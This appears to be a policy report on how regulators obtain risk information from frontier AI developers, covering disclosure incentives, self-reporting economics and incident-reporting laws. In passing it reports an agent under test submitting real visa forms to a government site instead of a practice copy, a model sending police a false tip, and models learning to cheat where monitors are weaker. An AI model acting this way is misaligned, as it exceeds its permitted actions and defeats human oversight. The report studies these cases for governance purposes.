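# Information sharing and prescriptive regulation in the oversight of AI developers

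## Why AI regulators depend on what developers tell them

Governments oversee the companies that build advanced AI mainly by telling them what to do or by finding out what they know. Suppose officials worry that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They could order every developer to run a particular test before releasing a model, and to hold the model back if it scores above a set level. Or they could order every developer to hand over the results of whatever tests it had run, and then decide whether to act. To write a test into law, officials must know beforehand which one to demand. They can ask for results while knowing much less, but then they depend on the company to test thoroughly and report honestly.

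This section is about frontier developers, the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A prescriptive rule is a legal requirement that fixes in advance what a developer must or must not do. Information-based oversight works mainly by obtaining, pooling or publishing what developers know about risk. It can be mandatory too, since a law can require a company to report an accident within a set number of days just as it can require a test. The two approaches differ in whether officials expect to make people safer through the conduct they require or through what they learn.

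### Between a fixed rule and a request for information

Most real proposals fall somewhere between these ends. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies lawyers' long-standing distinction between specific rules and broad principles to AI. Its example of a principle is that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and its example of a rule is that developers must evaluate models for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol. Rules give companies certainty and are easy to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and can turn safety work into box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new technology, but they leave companies unsure what complies and are harder for officials to enforce.

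Schuett and colleagues advise governments to start mostly with principles, closely monitor how developers apply them, build expertise, and write more rules over time. They say this advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Someone who rejects those assumptions has reason to want more rules sooner.

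Supervision relies more heavily on information. As Wills explains in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, it combines two powers that bank regulators have long held. Supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings, and they can decide how to respond to what they learn, from giving quiet advice to delaying a product. For AI, this would still depend on a prohibition, because Wills would have legislators forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a threshold amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.

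A release permit is government approval that a developer needs, in law or in practice, before it may release a model. It looks like the strictest form of control, though governments can use related powers just as bluntly, as when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026. An official who grants or refuses a permit has to judge a particular model, and before release nearly all the evidence about that model belongs to its developer. A permit system therefore needs at least as much information as a reporting scheme. This means that forms of oversight do not quite fit on a single scale from rules to information, because how much conduct the law fixes in advance is separate from how much officials get to see.

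### What only the developer sees

Information asymmetry is the gap between what a developer knows about its models and what the regulator knows. Some gap exists in every regulated industry, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that it is much wider for AI models that a company uses only in-house. Regulators cannot learn about these models from customer complaints, outside research or press coverage, as they can with models that are sold.

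A developer knows more about a model than regulators do even before the model exists. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company already knows when it starts training: the expected dates, the computing power, the data, the capability it expects to reach, and the security around the machines. The company later gets the results of internal tests, including any attempts by staff to defeat its safeguards.

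Regulators also depend on developers for information about models kept for internal use and the work those models do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions that only the company could answer: how much more capable its internal models are than the ones it sells, how long they run without a human steering them, and what proportion of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff became on average four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model. Outsiders had no way to measure that gain, though it bears directly on how fast the next model will arrive.

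Agent logs are the hardest of these records to replace. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions on its own, and its log records what it did. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy would not load, the model went to the State Department's live site and submitted the real form instead. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way, in May and August, and processed none of them. To the department, these were presumably just unfinished forms. Only Anthropic's records could show what the model's instructions had been and where it departed from them.

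This case fits the definition of a control incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or the human oversight their operator has imposed. It also covers near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. Hoefer points out that an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. People outside the company may well never hear of such an incident.

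Outsiders sometimes find out about a failure first, because one that reaches someone else's computers leaves evidence there. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the think tank GovAI, the public learned of recent agent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from the developers.

The developer doesn't know everything either. Howell (2024) observes in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* that even insiders are still learning what their systems can do. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company noticed only in late September. An inspector can't simply collect facts like these, because someone first has to keep the logs and read them.

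All this limits the rules that officials can write. For a compulsory test, for example, somebody has to choose a test that detects the danger, pick the score that should stop a release, and decide when a changed model needs testing again. Kwon and Casper describe a model that passes an assessment in January and then gets new training and new tools every day in February. By March it may be a different system, though no single change looked large enough to report. A duty to test "before release" also does not cover models that the company never releases.

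This is why some argue for gathering information before writing prescriptive rules. Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, expect reports from developers to help policymakers design better-targeted rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which officials may entrench policies that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. It presents California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as an attempt to ease the dilemma by generating evidence. But gathering information takes time, and a serious accident could happen before better rules are in place.

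Officials often can't demand the facts they need to establish that a law applies, such as how capable a model is and how the company uses it, until they have established that it applies. Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. It would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which companies to ask. New York requires large developers to register, so officials there know who the developers are, but not which models they run in-house. By contrast, US nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial protocols before testing starts.

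Belfield offers a partial way to check what a company says. The length of a training run, the computing power, the amount of data and the expected capability should be roughly proportional. If a company's figures are out of proportion, an official has grounds to ask more questions, even without seeing the model.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Information can leave a company by several routes, which people often confuse. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes these routes as follows.

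Information sharing is the continual exchange of findings among developers, researchers and governments before anything has gone wrong. It is usually voluntary and depends on trust. In incident reporting, a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it, though companies can also report voluntarily. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, often within hours and while the facts are still unclear.

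The visa forms case could have involved sharing, reporting and response. Sharing would have meant Anthropic warning other developers that agents may leave a practice site when a page fails to load. Anthropic's notice to the government was reporting. Response would be stopping the agent and checking what it had submitted. Receiving a notice does not give an authority the staff or skill to act on it.

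Whether the scheme should cover near misses is contentious. The Frontier Model Forum would generally leave them to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad reporting duties bury serious cases and discourage early warnings. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover them. The Forum's members would be subject to any such duty, which is a reason for some caution about its view, but that does not make its concern about officials being overwhelmed by trivial reports any less valid.

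### The authorities and laws at the end of 2026

Reporting needs someone to receive the report, and the arrangements are new.

- European Union: the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the EU AI Office receives reports of serious incidents.
- EU Code of Practice: this July 2025 document sets out how developers that sign it can meet those duties.
- California: SB 53 became law in September 2025.
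- New York: the RAISE Act, a close relative of SB 53, became law in December 2025.
- Illinois: the state had enacted its own frontier AI law by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).
- US federal law: no single statute was aimed at frontier developers as of September 2026, as Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, report.
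- Super Intelligence Force: this White House task force told developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately.
- CAISSI: the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the US standards agency NIST, wrote the October 2026 guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
- Government testers: British and American officials have tested unreleased safeguards with the agreement of Anthropic and OpenAI.

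### Do strict controls make developers less forthcoming?

A common objection to strict controls is that they cut off the information that oversight depends on. Different people may mean different things by this, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

A developer that knows about a failure may keep it from the authorities, or describe it late and in guarded language. Hoefer explains that companies are tempted to do this because a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove.

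If finding a problem can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a delayed release, developers may avoid looking for problems. A company could run fewer tests or delete its logs sooner. This would be harder to catch than a company hiding a problem it had found, because there would be no document for an employee to leak.

Or they may mean that developers share less with each other. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or giving rivals an advantage. It adds that companies will rationally hold back from a forum if taking part can trigger a duty to report. Strict regulation explains only some of this reluctance, since companies would fear helping a rival even under the mildest regulator.

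"Strict" can also mean several things here. Lawmakers can penalise the failure that a company reports, penalise hiding it, impose a duty to test, or take the power to block a release. A heavy fine for concealment gives a company a reason to report what it knows, but perhaps also a reason to avoid finding out more, which a duty to test helps counter. Wills even expects companies to share more when supervisors have discretion, because companies know that candour can earn them lighter oversight.

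The opposite claim is that developers disclose little that hurts them unless someone compels them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known precedents. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies publicly stressed doubt, and the evidence came out only through litigation, which was settled in 1998. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. But the precedents show that a company can stay silent for decades under light regulation, so fear of strict rules cannot be the only cause of silence.

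Anthropic's report of the visa forms is evidence against the strongest form of this claim, since the company itself went to the government. It is hard to judge how strong this evidence is, because outsiders cannot count the cases that a company has kept to itself. Merken and Scarcella note that a US company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly.

Both claims could be true. Developers may withhold damaging findings under a lenient regulator, and withhold more of them, or do less to look for them, under a harsh one. To tell how much the penalties matter, researchers would want to compare similar companies under different penalties over several years. The oldest state law on frontier AI dates only from September 2025, so most of the evidence has to come from industries that regulators have overseen for much longer.

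## How penalties change what a developer looks for and what it reports

A developer whose model may have a dangerous fault must decide whether to look for it and, if it finds one, whether to tell the authorities. Penalties affect both decisions, sometimes in opposite directions. A small mathematical model with made-up numbers shows how.

### A model with one fault

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI model that has a 20 percent chance (p = 0.2) of containing a serious fault, such as an easy way around its safeguards. Testing for the fault costs $3 million (c). If the test finds the fault, the developer pays $10 million (k) to fix it. If the developer never finds an existing fault, it eventually loses $50 million (L) through emergency repairs, lost customers and lawsuits.

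The reporting penalty, S, is everything a developer loses by reporting a fault, including fines, delay, lawsuits and bad publicity. Part of it has nothing to do with regulators. Charnock and colleagues point out, for example, that details about in-house models could show competitors how a company divides its computing power, or that it has begun a new training run.

A hidden fault comes to light with probability q, and the developer then pays a fine, F, of 100, so hiding a fault costs qF on average. A developer that has found a fault will report it if S is less than qF and hide it otherwise.

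Knowing this, the developer can work backwards and decide whether to test at all. Testing pays if

p × (L − k − the smaller of S and qF) > c

The test makes a difference only if the fault exists, which happens one time in five. The developer then avoids a loss of 50 but pays 10 for the fix, plus the cost of reporting or hiding, whichever is lower. The net gain from testing is the left side of the formula minus c.

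| Cost of reporting (S) | Chance of exposure (q) | Average cost of hiding (qF) | Net gain from testing | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any above 0 | above 0 | 5 | Tests and reports |
| 30 | 0.1 | 10 | 3 | Tests and hides |
| 30 | 0.4 | 40 | −1 | Does not test |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 4 | Tests and reports |

When reporting carries no penalty, the expected gain from testing is 0.2 × 40 = 8, or 5 after subtracting the 3 for the test, so the developer tests and reports what it finds.

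If reporting now costs 30 and only one in ten hidden faults is discovered, hiding a fault costs 10 on average, so the developer hides it. The developer still gains 3 by testing and still fixes the fault, but officials learn nothing, and other developers whose models have the same fault get no warning.

Suppose a government responds to this secrecy by hiring inspectors, which raises the chance of exposure to 40 percent. Hiding a fault now costs 40 and reporting it costs 30, so a developer that had found one would report it. But the developer now has less reason to look for faults. If it finds one, it pays 10 for the fix and 30 for the report to avoid a loss of 50, which saves it only 10. With a one-in-five chance of finding a fault, the expected saving is 2, and the test costs 3, so the developer stops testing. This is worse than the secrecy, because any fault now stays in the model and nobody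 knows about it.

The government does better in the last row of the table, where it lowers the cost of reporting to 5 and leaves the chance of exposure at 10 percent. The developer then gains 4 by testing and reports any fault it finds.

With these numbers, testing is worthwhile for the developer only if the cheaper of reporting and hiding costs less than 25. So if reporting costs 30, no fine for hiding can get the developer both to test and to report voluntarily. A small expected fine leaves it testing and hiding, and a large one makes it stop testing. If reporting costs less than 25, a large enough expected fine for hiding will get the developer to do both. Heavier fines work no better than more inspectors here, since only the product of q and F matters.

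### Reporting what the company already knows

The rule that a developer reports when S is less than qF comes from the economics of law enforcement. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who decide whether to do something harmful and authorities who examine some of them at random. Anyone who reports their own harmful act pays a fixed sanction and avoids examination, while anyone who stays silent risks a larger sanction. People report if the fixed sanction is no greater than the larger one multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

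Kaplow and Shavell find that the government should set the largest possible sanction for those it catches, and charge those who report themselves exactly what they would have paid on average by staying silent. If the fine is 100 and the chance of being caught is 10 percent, a company that reports itself should pay 10.

Leniency doesn't make wrongdoing cheaper here, because a wrongdoer expects to pay 10 either way. But the government saves money by carrying out fewer inspections. If 200 of 1,000 companies have broken a rule and an agency inspects one in ten, it carries out 100 inspections without self-reporting. With self-reporting, the 200 offenders come forward and the agency inspects one in ten of the remaining 800, which takes 80 inspections. It also collects 10 from each of the 200 offenders, the same total as if it had caught 20 and fined each of them 100. Companies that dislike risk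 also gain, since they pay a known amount instead of risking a larger fine.

The government still has to carry out inspections, however, because if the chance of exposure fell to zero, the sanction for reporting would have to fall to zero too. Inspectors' mistakes also lower the chance of exposure. If officials inspect one company in five but miss half the violations, the real chance of exposure is 10 percent, and the sanction for reporting has to be reduced accordingly. This could be a serious problem for AI, where an official might have a company's logs and still not see what went wrong.

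The scheme calls for much bigger discounts than governments usually give. If an offender has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, reporting the offense should reduce the penalty by 90 percent. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often modest even where an offender who stays silent has a good chance of escaping punishment. They also think the discount should be large for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence, and small once they have a lot. By that reasoning, a developer that reports a fault nobody else has noticed should get far better treatment than one that reports after a victim has complained.

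A government cannot always get a developer to report a fault by waiving its own fines. Suppose reporting would cost the developer 15 in lawsuits, lost secrets and bad press, while hiding the fault would cost it 10 on average. The developer would hide the fault even if the government waived every fine for reporting it. Officials would then have to reduce the other costs of reporting, for instance by keeping reports confidential, or increase the expected penalty for hiding. Aviation regulators waive punishment for many pilots who report their own mistakes, but the same policy might not be enough for a company with a lot to lose in court.

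Reports also cost money to process, so Kaplow and Shavell conclude that it can be sensible to leave minor violations out of a self-reporting scheme and punish them only when they are discovered. This supports the Frontier Model Forum's point that officials can receive too many trivial reports. It doesn't settle whether a near miss is trivial, since a near miss may do no damage and still be the best available warning of a disaster.

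An American amnesty gives some idea of how much companies can withhold from regulators. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their scientific studies of toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. The EPA once offered to waive penalties for five years for companies that handed over studies they should have disclosed earlier. It received 11,000 studies, according to *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004).

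Like the developer that tests and hides the results, these companies had done the research but didn't report it until the amnesty lowered the penalties. Some said that they had never meant to conceal anything and that the rules had been unclear, so not all 11,000 studies are evidence of deliberate secrecy. Because the studies already existed, we can't tell from the amnesty whether the duty to disclose had discouraged companies from doing others.

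Penalties may have a comparable effect on AI models. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) analyzes a theoretical model of training in which a system loses its reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating. Hochberg finds that on tasks the system isn't confident of solving, it can learn to cheat where the monitor is less likely to notice. Because the theory is about AI models in training, it is an analogy for how developers respond to regulators, not evidence of it.

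### Why silence does not give a company away

Kaplow and Shavell mostly assume that offenders know what they have done. They mention as an exception a company that doesn't realise one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance. Such a company can't report the violation, however much reporting would reduce its penalty. The developer that stopped testing also can't report what it doesn't know, though its ignorance is deliberate.

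Outsiders might recognise this and treat silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made an argument of this kind in 1981, which economists now call unravelling. Suppose four developers have each measured how dangerous their model is, with scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, where 40 is the worst. Outsiders know the four scores but not which developer got which. If all four stay silent, outsiders assume that each model scores the average, 25.

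The developers with scores of 10 and 20 publish because it makes them look better. Outsiders now assume an average of 35 for the two that are left, so the developer with 30 has a reason to publish as well. Only the developer with the worst model stays silent, and outsiders can infer its score from that, so all four scores become known without a disclosure law.

If this worked, officials would hardly need to require reporting, because they could assume the worst about any company that kept quiet. But the argument holds only if publishing costs little, outsiders can trust a published score, and everyone knows that every developer has a score to publish. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose, companies with bad news can stay silent.

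If we add four more developers that never tested, the best guess about each of their models is 25. The developers with scores of 10 and 20 still publish. The silent group is now the four that didn't test and the two with scores of 30 and 40, and the average for these six is about 28. The developers with 30 and 40 stay silent because they would look worse if they published. Outsiders suspect the whole group a little, but they can't tell which two developers are hiding their scores. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) write in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that firms with bad results can "ride on the coattails" of firms that don't know their own.

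Companies that are ignorant would like to prove it, since they suffer from the suspicion that they are withholding information. Polinsky and Shavell assume that they can't, because a private auditor can't reliably verify that a company lacks a piece of information. A government has a better chance, since it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath.

These points apply quite strongly to frontier developers because outsiders often do not know which tests a company has run. Silence about a danger could mean that the company found nothing, that it found something and kept quiet, or that it never looked. Publishing a finding can also be expensive, which gives even a fairly safe company a reason to say nothing. Unravelling is incomplete in older industries too. Hospitals generally did not publish death rates adjusted for how ill their patients were, and schools generally did not publish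 test scores, until a law required them to.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Requiring every company to disclose what it knows is meant to stop companies from hiding problems by staying silent, but it can also discourage them from testing for problems. In the model in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), testing costs nothing, and sellers test and disclose the results when disclosure is voluntary but may not when it is mandatory.

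The explanation is how buyers interpret silence. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, and the seller can remove that suspicion by testing and publishing. If the law forces every seller that has tested to publish, silence means that the seller hasn't tested. Buyers then have no reason to think worse of its product than of any other, so the seller has less reason to test.

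The scores from the previous example show the size of the effect. Under voluntary disclosure, outsiders judge an untested model at about 28. A developer that tests has an equal chance of getting 10, 20, 30 or 40. It can publish a 10 or 20 and hide a 30 or 40, in which case outsiders again assume about 28. On average, outsiders then judge its model at about 22, more than 6 points better than if it hadn't tested. If disclosure is mandatory, outsiders judge an untested model at 25, which is also the average score for a tested one, so testing doesn't improve the developer's reputation on average.

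Polinsky and Shavell find the same two effects in a fuller model where testing is costly. A firm that tests does better under voluntary disclosure because it can withhold a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test does worse because customers distrust it. Firms therefore test more when disclosure is voluntary. Under a mandatory rule they still do some testing, because knowing the risk helps them set the right price, but they usually gain less from it than society does. Polinsky and Shavell show that the firm's gain is exactly half of society's if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.

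They conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes firms reveal more of what they know. Under voluntary disclosure, more firms find out how safe their products are, and customers hear more good news about the safe ones.

This second benefit is of limited use to someone regulating frontier AI, who mainly wants to learn about unfavorable findings. In that respect, the case for voluntary disclosure is weaker for AI than for ordinary products. But an AI developer can often make its product safer after learning that it is dangerous, which the firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model can't do. If the developer quietly fixes what it finds, the testing that secrecy encourages has a value that their model leaves out.

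In both models, the firm's loss comes entirely from customers, and no regulator punishes it for what it discloses. The developer in the numerical example loses money for more reasons, but the mechanism is similar, since a rule that makes it reveal a bad result also makes it less eager to look for one.

### What a duty to test can repair

Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly regulate testing, it could require disclosure without worrying that companies would stop testing.

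The developer that stopped testing would be worse off by 1 if it tested, so it will test only if it loses more than 1 by not testing. Suppose the law requires the test and the expected penalty for skipping it is 2. The developer now loses 1 by testing and 2 by not testing, so it tests. If it finds a fault, it reports it, because it loses 30 by reporting and 40 by hiding the fault. The small penalty for skipping the test therefore restores both testing and reporting.

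The average penalty for skipping the test, counting the cases nobody notices, has to exceed 1. If officials catch only one in ten developers that skip it, the fine must be above 10. The duty to test also needs a serious penalty for hiding results, because a developer with only a 10 percent chance of exposure already tests without any duty and would go on hiding what it finds.

Officials have a harder time making sure the testing is any good. Suppose the developer could run a token test that costs 0.5 and never finds anything. It would lose only 0.5, compared with 1 for the real test, so it would choose the token test, which would satisfy a badly written law. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples from American product rules. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier, and they needn't test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must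 expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but needn't test for longer or check whether the smoke is poisonous.

Letting a company choose its own test can also limit what officials learn. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study sellers who choose both what to test and what to disclose, and expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate. If a developer could satisfy the law by reporting only a pass, officials would learn little about how close its model came to failing. DeMarzo and colleagues also find that a higher standard for certification can make the market better informed.

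Governments can also encourage testing by making undiscovered faults more expensive. If the developer that stopped testing stood to lose 60 instead of 50 from an unfound fault, it would gain 1 by testing and would report the result. Courts can do this through strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability it no longer matters whether disclosure is mandatory, because customers know they will be compensated either way. Negligence rules do not have this effect, because they make a company pay only if it took too little care. A careful company therefore escapes liability and has the same reasons as before to avoid testing.

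Lawsuits can discourage developers from reporting problems, because a candid report helps the people who sue. The threat of liability is also weakest for the largest disasters, because no company can pay out more than it owns.

These results depend especially on two assumptions. The first is that the developer loses nothing by being ignorant, apart from the 50 it loses if the fault later causes trouble. A duty to test changes that directly. The second is that a developer that hides a fault still fixes it. In practice, the repair could reveal the fault, for example if it meant withdrawing a popular product.

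Suppose the developer can't repair the fault without revealing it, reporting costs 30, and the chance of exposure is 10 percent. Fixing and reporting the fault would cost 40. Hiding it would cost 60, with 50 from the unrepaired fault and 10 from the average fine, so the developer would report any fault it found. But testing would leave it worse off by 1, so it would not test. It tested in the earlier case only because it could repair the fault in secret.

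Real developers also have reasons to test that aren't in the formula. They test models to make them better products, and many of their engineers want to know, regardless of the law, whether a model is dangerous. Deliberate ignorance is therefore less likely for faults that annoy customers than for faults that mainly hurt other people. The formula also covers a single decision, whereas a company that deals with the same officials for years may report faults to earn their trust.

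### Getting information out of an industry

Information that one company gives a regulator can lead to rules for all its competitors, so companies benefit when the others stay silent. The discussion so far has left this out by considering a single developer. Coglianese and colleagues analyse the interaction as a game and ask how regulators can get companies to share what they know.

In the simplest example, two firms each choose whether to talk to the regulator. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one talks, it gets 8 and the silent firm gets 0. If both talk, each gets 6. If each expects the other to stay silent, both do best by staying silent, and the regulator learns nothing.

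Now suppose that one firm would get 11 by being the only one to talk, perhaps because the resulting rules would hurt its competitor more. That firm does better by talking whatever the other firm does. The other firm expects this and talks too, to avoid getting 0. Both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Sometimes both firms talk just because each worries that the other might gain by talking.

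Regulators can therefore look for a company that already stands to benefit from sharing information, or create a benefit with rewards and penalties.

The aerosol industry shows how the first can work. In the 1970s, its companies tried to unite against a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the propellant gases in many spray cans. S.C. Johnson Wax broke with the others and announced that it would remove CFCs from all its products, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. A ban would cost the company little because it had had a water-based alternative for two decades and few of its products contained CFCs.

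In the earlier model's terms, the cost of reporting varies by company, and for some it is below zero. An AI developer that already pays for an expensive safeguard might willingly tell officials what goes wrong without it, since a rule requiring the safeguard would cost its competitors more. Officials can learn a lot this way, but they should expect the company to choose facts that serve its own interests, and the rule it wants may suit nobody else.

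Companies can punish a competitor that shares information with regulators. A former vice president of a large American retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that after the firm cooperated with regulators, others in the industry spoke badly of it, withheld their support on later legislation and occasionally tried to hold up its construction projects. Regulators therefore have to protect their sources, for instance by waiting to use a fact until they have confirmed it elsewhere.

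A regulator with the legal power could order every company to hand over what it knows, including companies that would never volunteer it. But officials need to know what to ask for, and companies rarely disclose more than they are asked for. Officials also find it hard to tell whether an answer is complete. Coglianese and colleagues add that such demands are politically unpopular and that Congress has restricted agencies' use of large surveys.

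Making approval depend on disclosure also has a weakness, because a company benefits only when the information it discloses is favourable. When the drug company Eli Lilly applied to sell Oraflex in the United States, it failed to tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths overseas. The drug reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States before the company withdrew it. A permit system for AI models would give developers the same incentive to withhold unfavourable information.

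Officials can sometimes use statements that companies made for other purposes. In the 1990s, the FDA wanted to show that tobacco companies controlled the nicotine in cigarettes, but its chemists ran hundreds of tests and learned nothing useful. The companies had, however, described their methods of controlling nicotine in patent applications, because they wanted to impress the Patent Office. AI developers likewise have reasons to describe their models' abilities in detail to customers and investors.

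Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to look for willing sources before issuing orders, if there is time. An order puts the two sides in opposition, which can be hard to undo. Orders make more sense when the matter is urgent, nobody seems willing to talk, or officials only want to confirm something they already know.

Their most contentious advice is to use both strategies informally and out of public view, which they argue works best because competitors then find it harder to retaliate. Public procedures seem to bring in much less information. They cite William West's study of sixteen proposed rules that agencies changed before adopting them, in which new factual information from public comments substantially influenced only one.

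They accept that private contact can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but they think some secrecy is worth the risk. Their evidence is mostly individual cases and interviews, which show that informal contact can produce information but not how often it produces bad rules instead. The danger may be greater than usual for frontier AI because there are only a few companies, and an official who depends on one of them for technical explanations may have nobody independent to check those explanations with.

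## Incident reports required by law

Incident reporting laws require companies to hand over information, but only after something has gone wrong. Officials only have to describe the kinds of event that must be reported, though they then depend on companies to recognise such events and disclose them.

### From the event to the lesson

Suppose an AI agent working inside a developer deletes a supplier's files. The developer can report this only if someone notices it. Its logs may record every step, but with thousands of agents running, staff will never read most of them, and the supplier may blame its own employees. Legal deadlines for reporting usually start when the company finds out about an incident, so a developer that doesn't notice the deletion would not be breaching one.

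Someone at the company then has to decide whether the event meets the legal definition. An engineer may think of it as a bug, and a lawyer has reasons to read the definition narrowly. Officials can't correct a mistaken decision not to report, because they never hear about it.

Companies must report qualifying events by a deadline. A long deadline leaves other developers exposed to the same fault, but a short one produces reports with little detail. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some deadlines are set as if the company already knew the cause, which leads to premature and unreliable reports. Legislators can avoid this by requiring a brief notice first and the details later.

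It also matters who receives the report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries, distinguishes between systems run by regulators and those run by agencies without regulatory powers. A company can be franker with an agency that cannot punish it, but such an agency also can't make the company change anything.

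After an incident is reported, someone has to work out why it happened. The developer has the logs and the people who understand them, but it also has an interest in ending the investigation before it finds anything embarrassing. Other developers need to learn the cause too, or they may repeat the mistake. Keeping reports confidential makes this harder, but companies would report less without confidentiality.

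### What the laws require

In SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a critical safety incident is any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
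- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definitions.

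Only the deception clause covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone. If criminals steal the weights of a developer's most dangerous model, the developer does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt.

The EU's threshold is much lower, with no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most capable ones) must report incidents that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The Code of Practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

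| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Act: "without undue delay"; Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
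| If someone's life is in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect confidential information |
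| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Duty since August 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on July 6, Wilson Sonsini reports. So only California and the EU had reporting duties in force when AI agents caused a series of incidents during 2026.

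When a reporting period starts can matter as much as its length. California's 15-day period begins when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that spends a month debating whether an event qualifies could argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour period can also begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes a long internal debate riskier.

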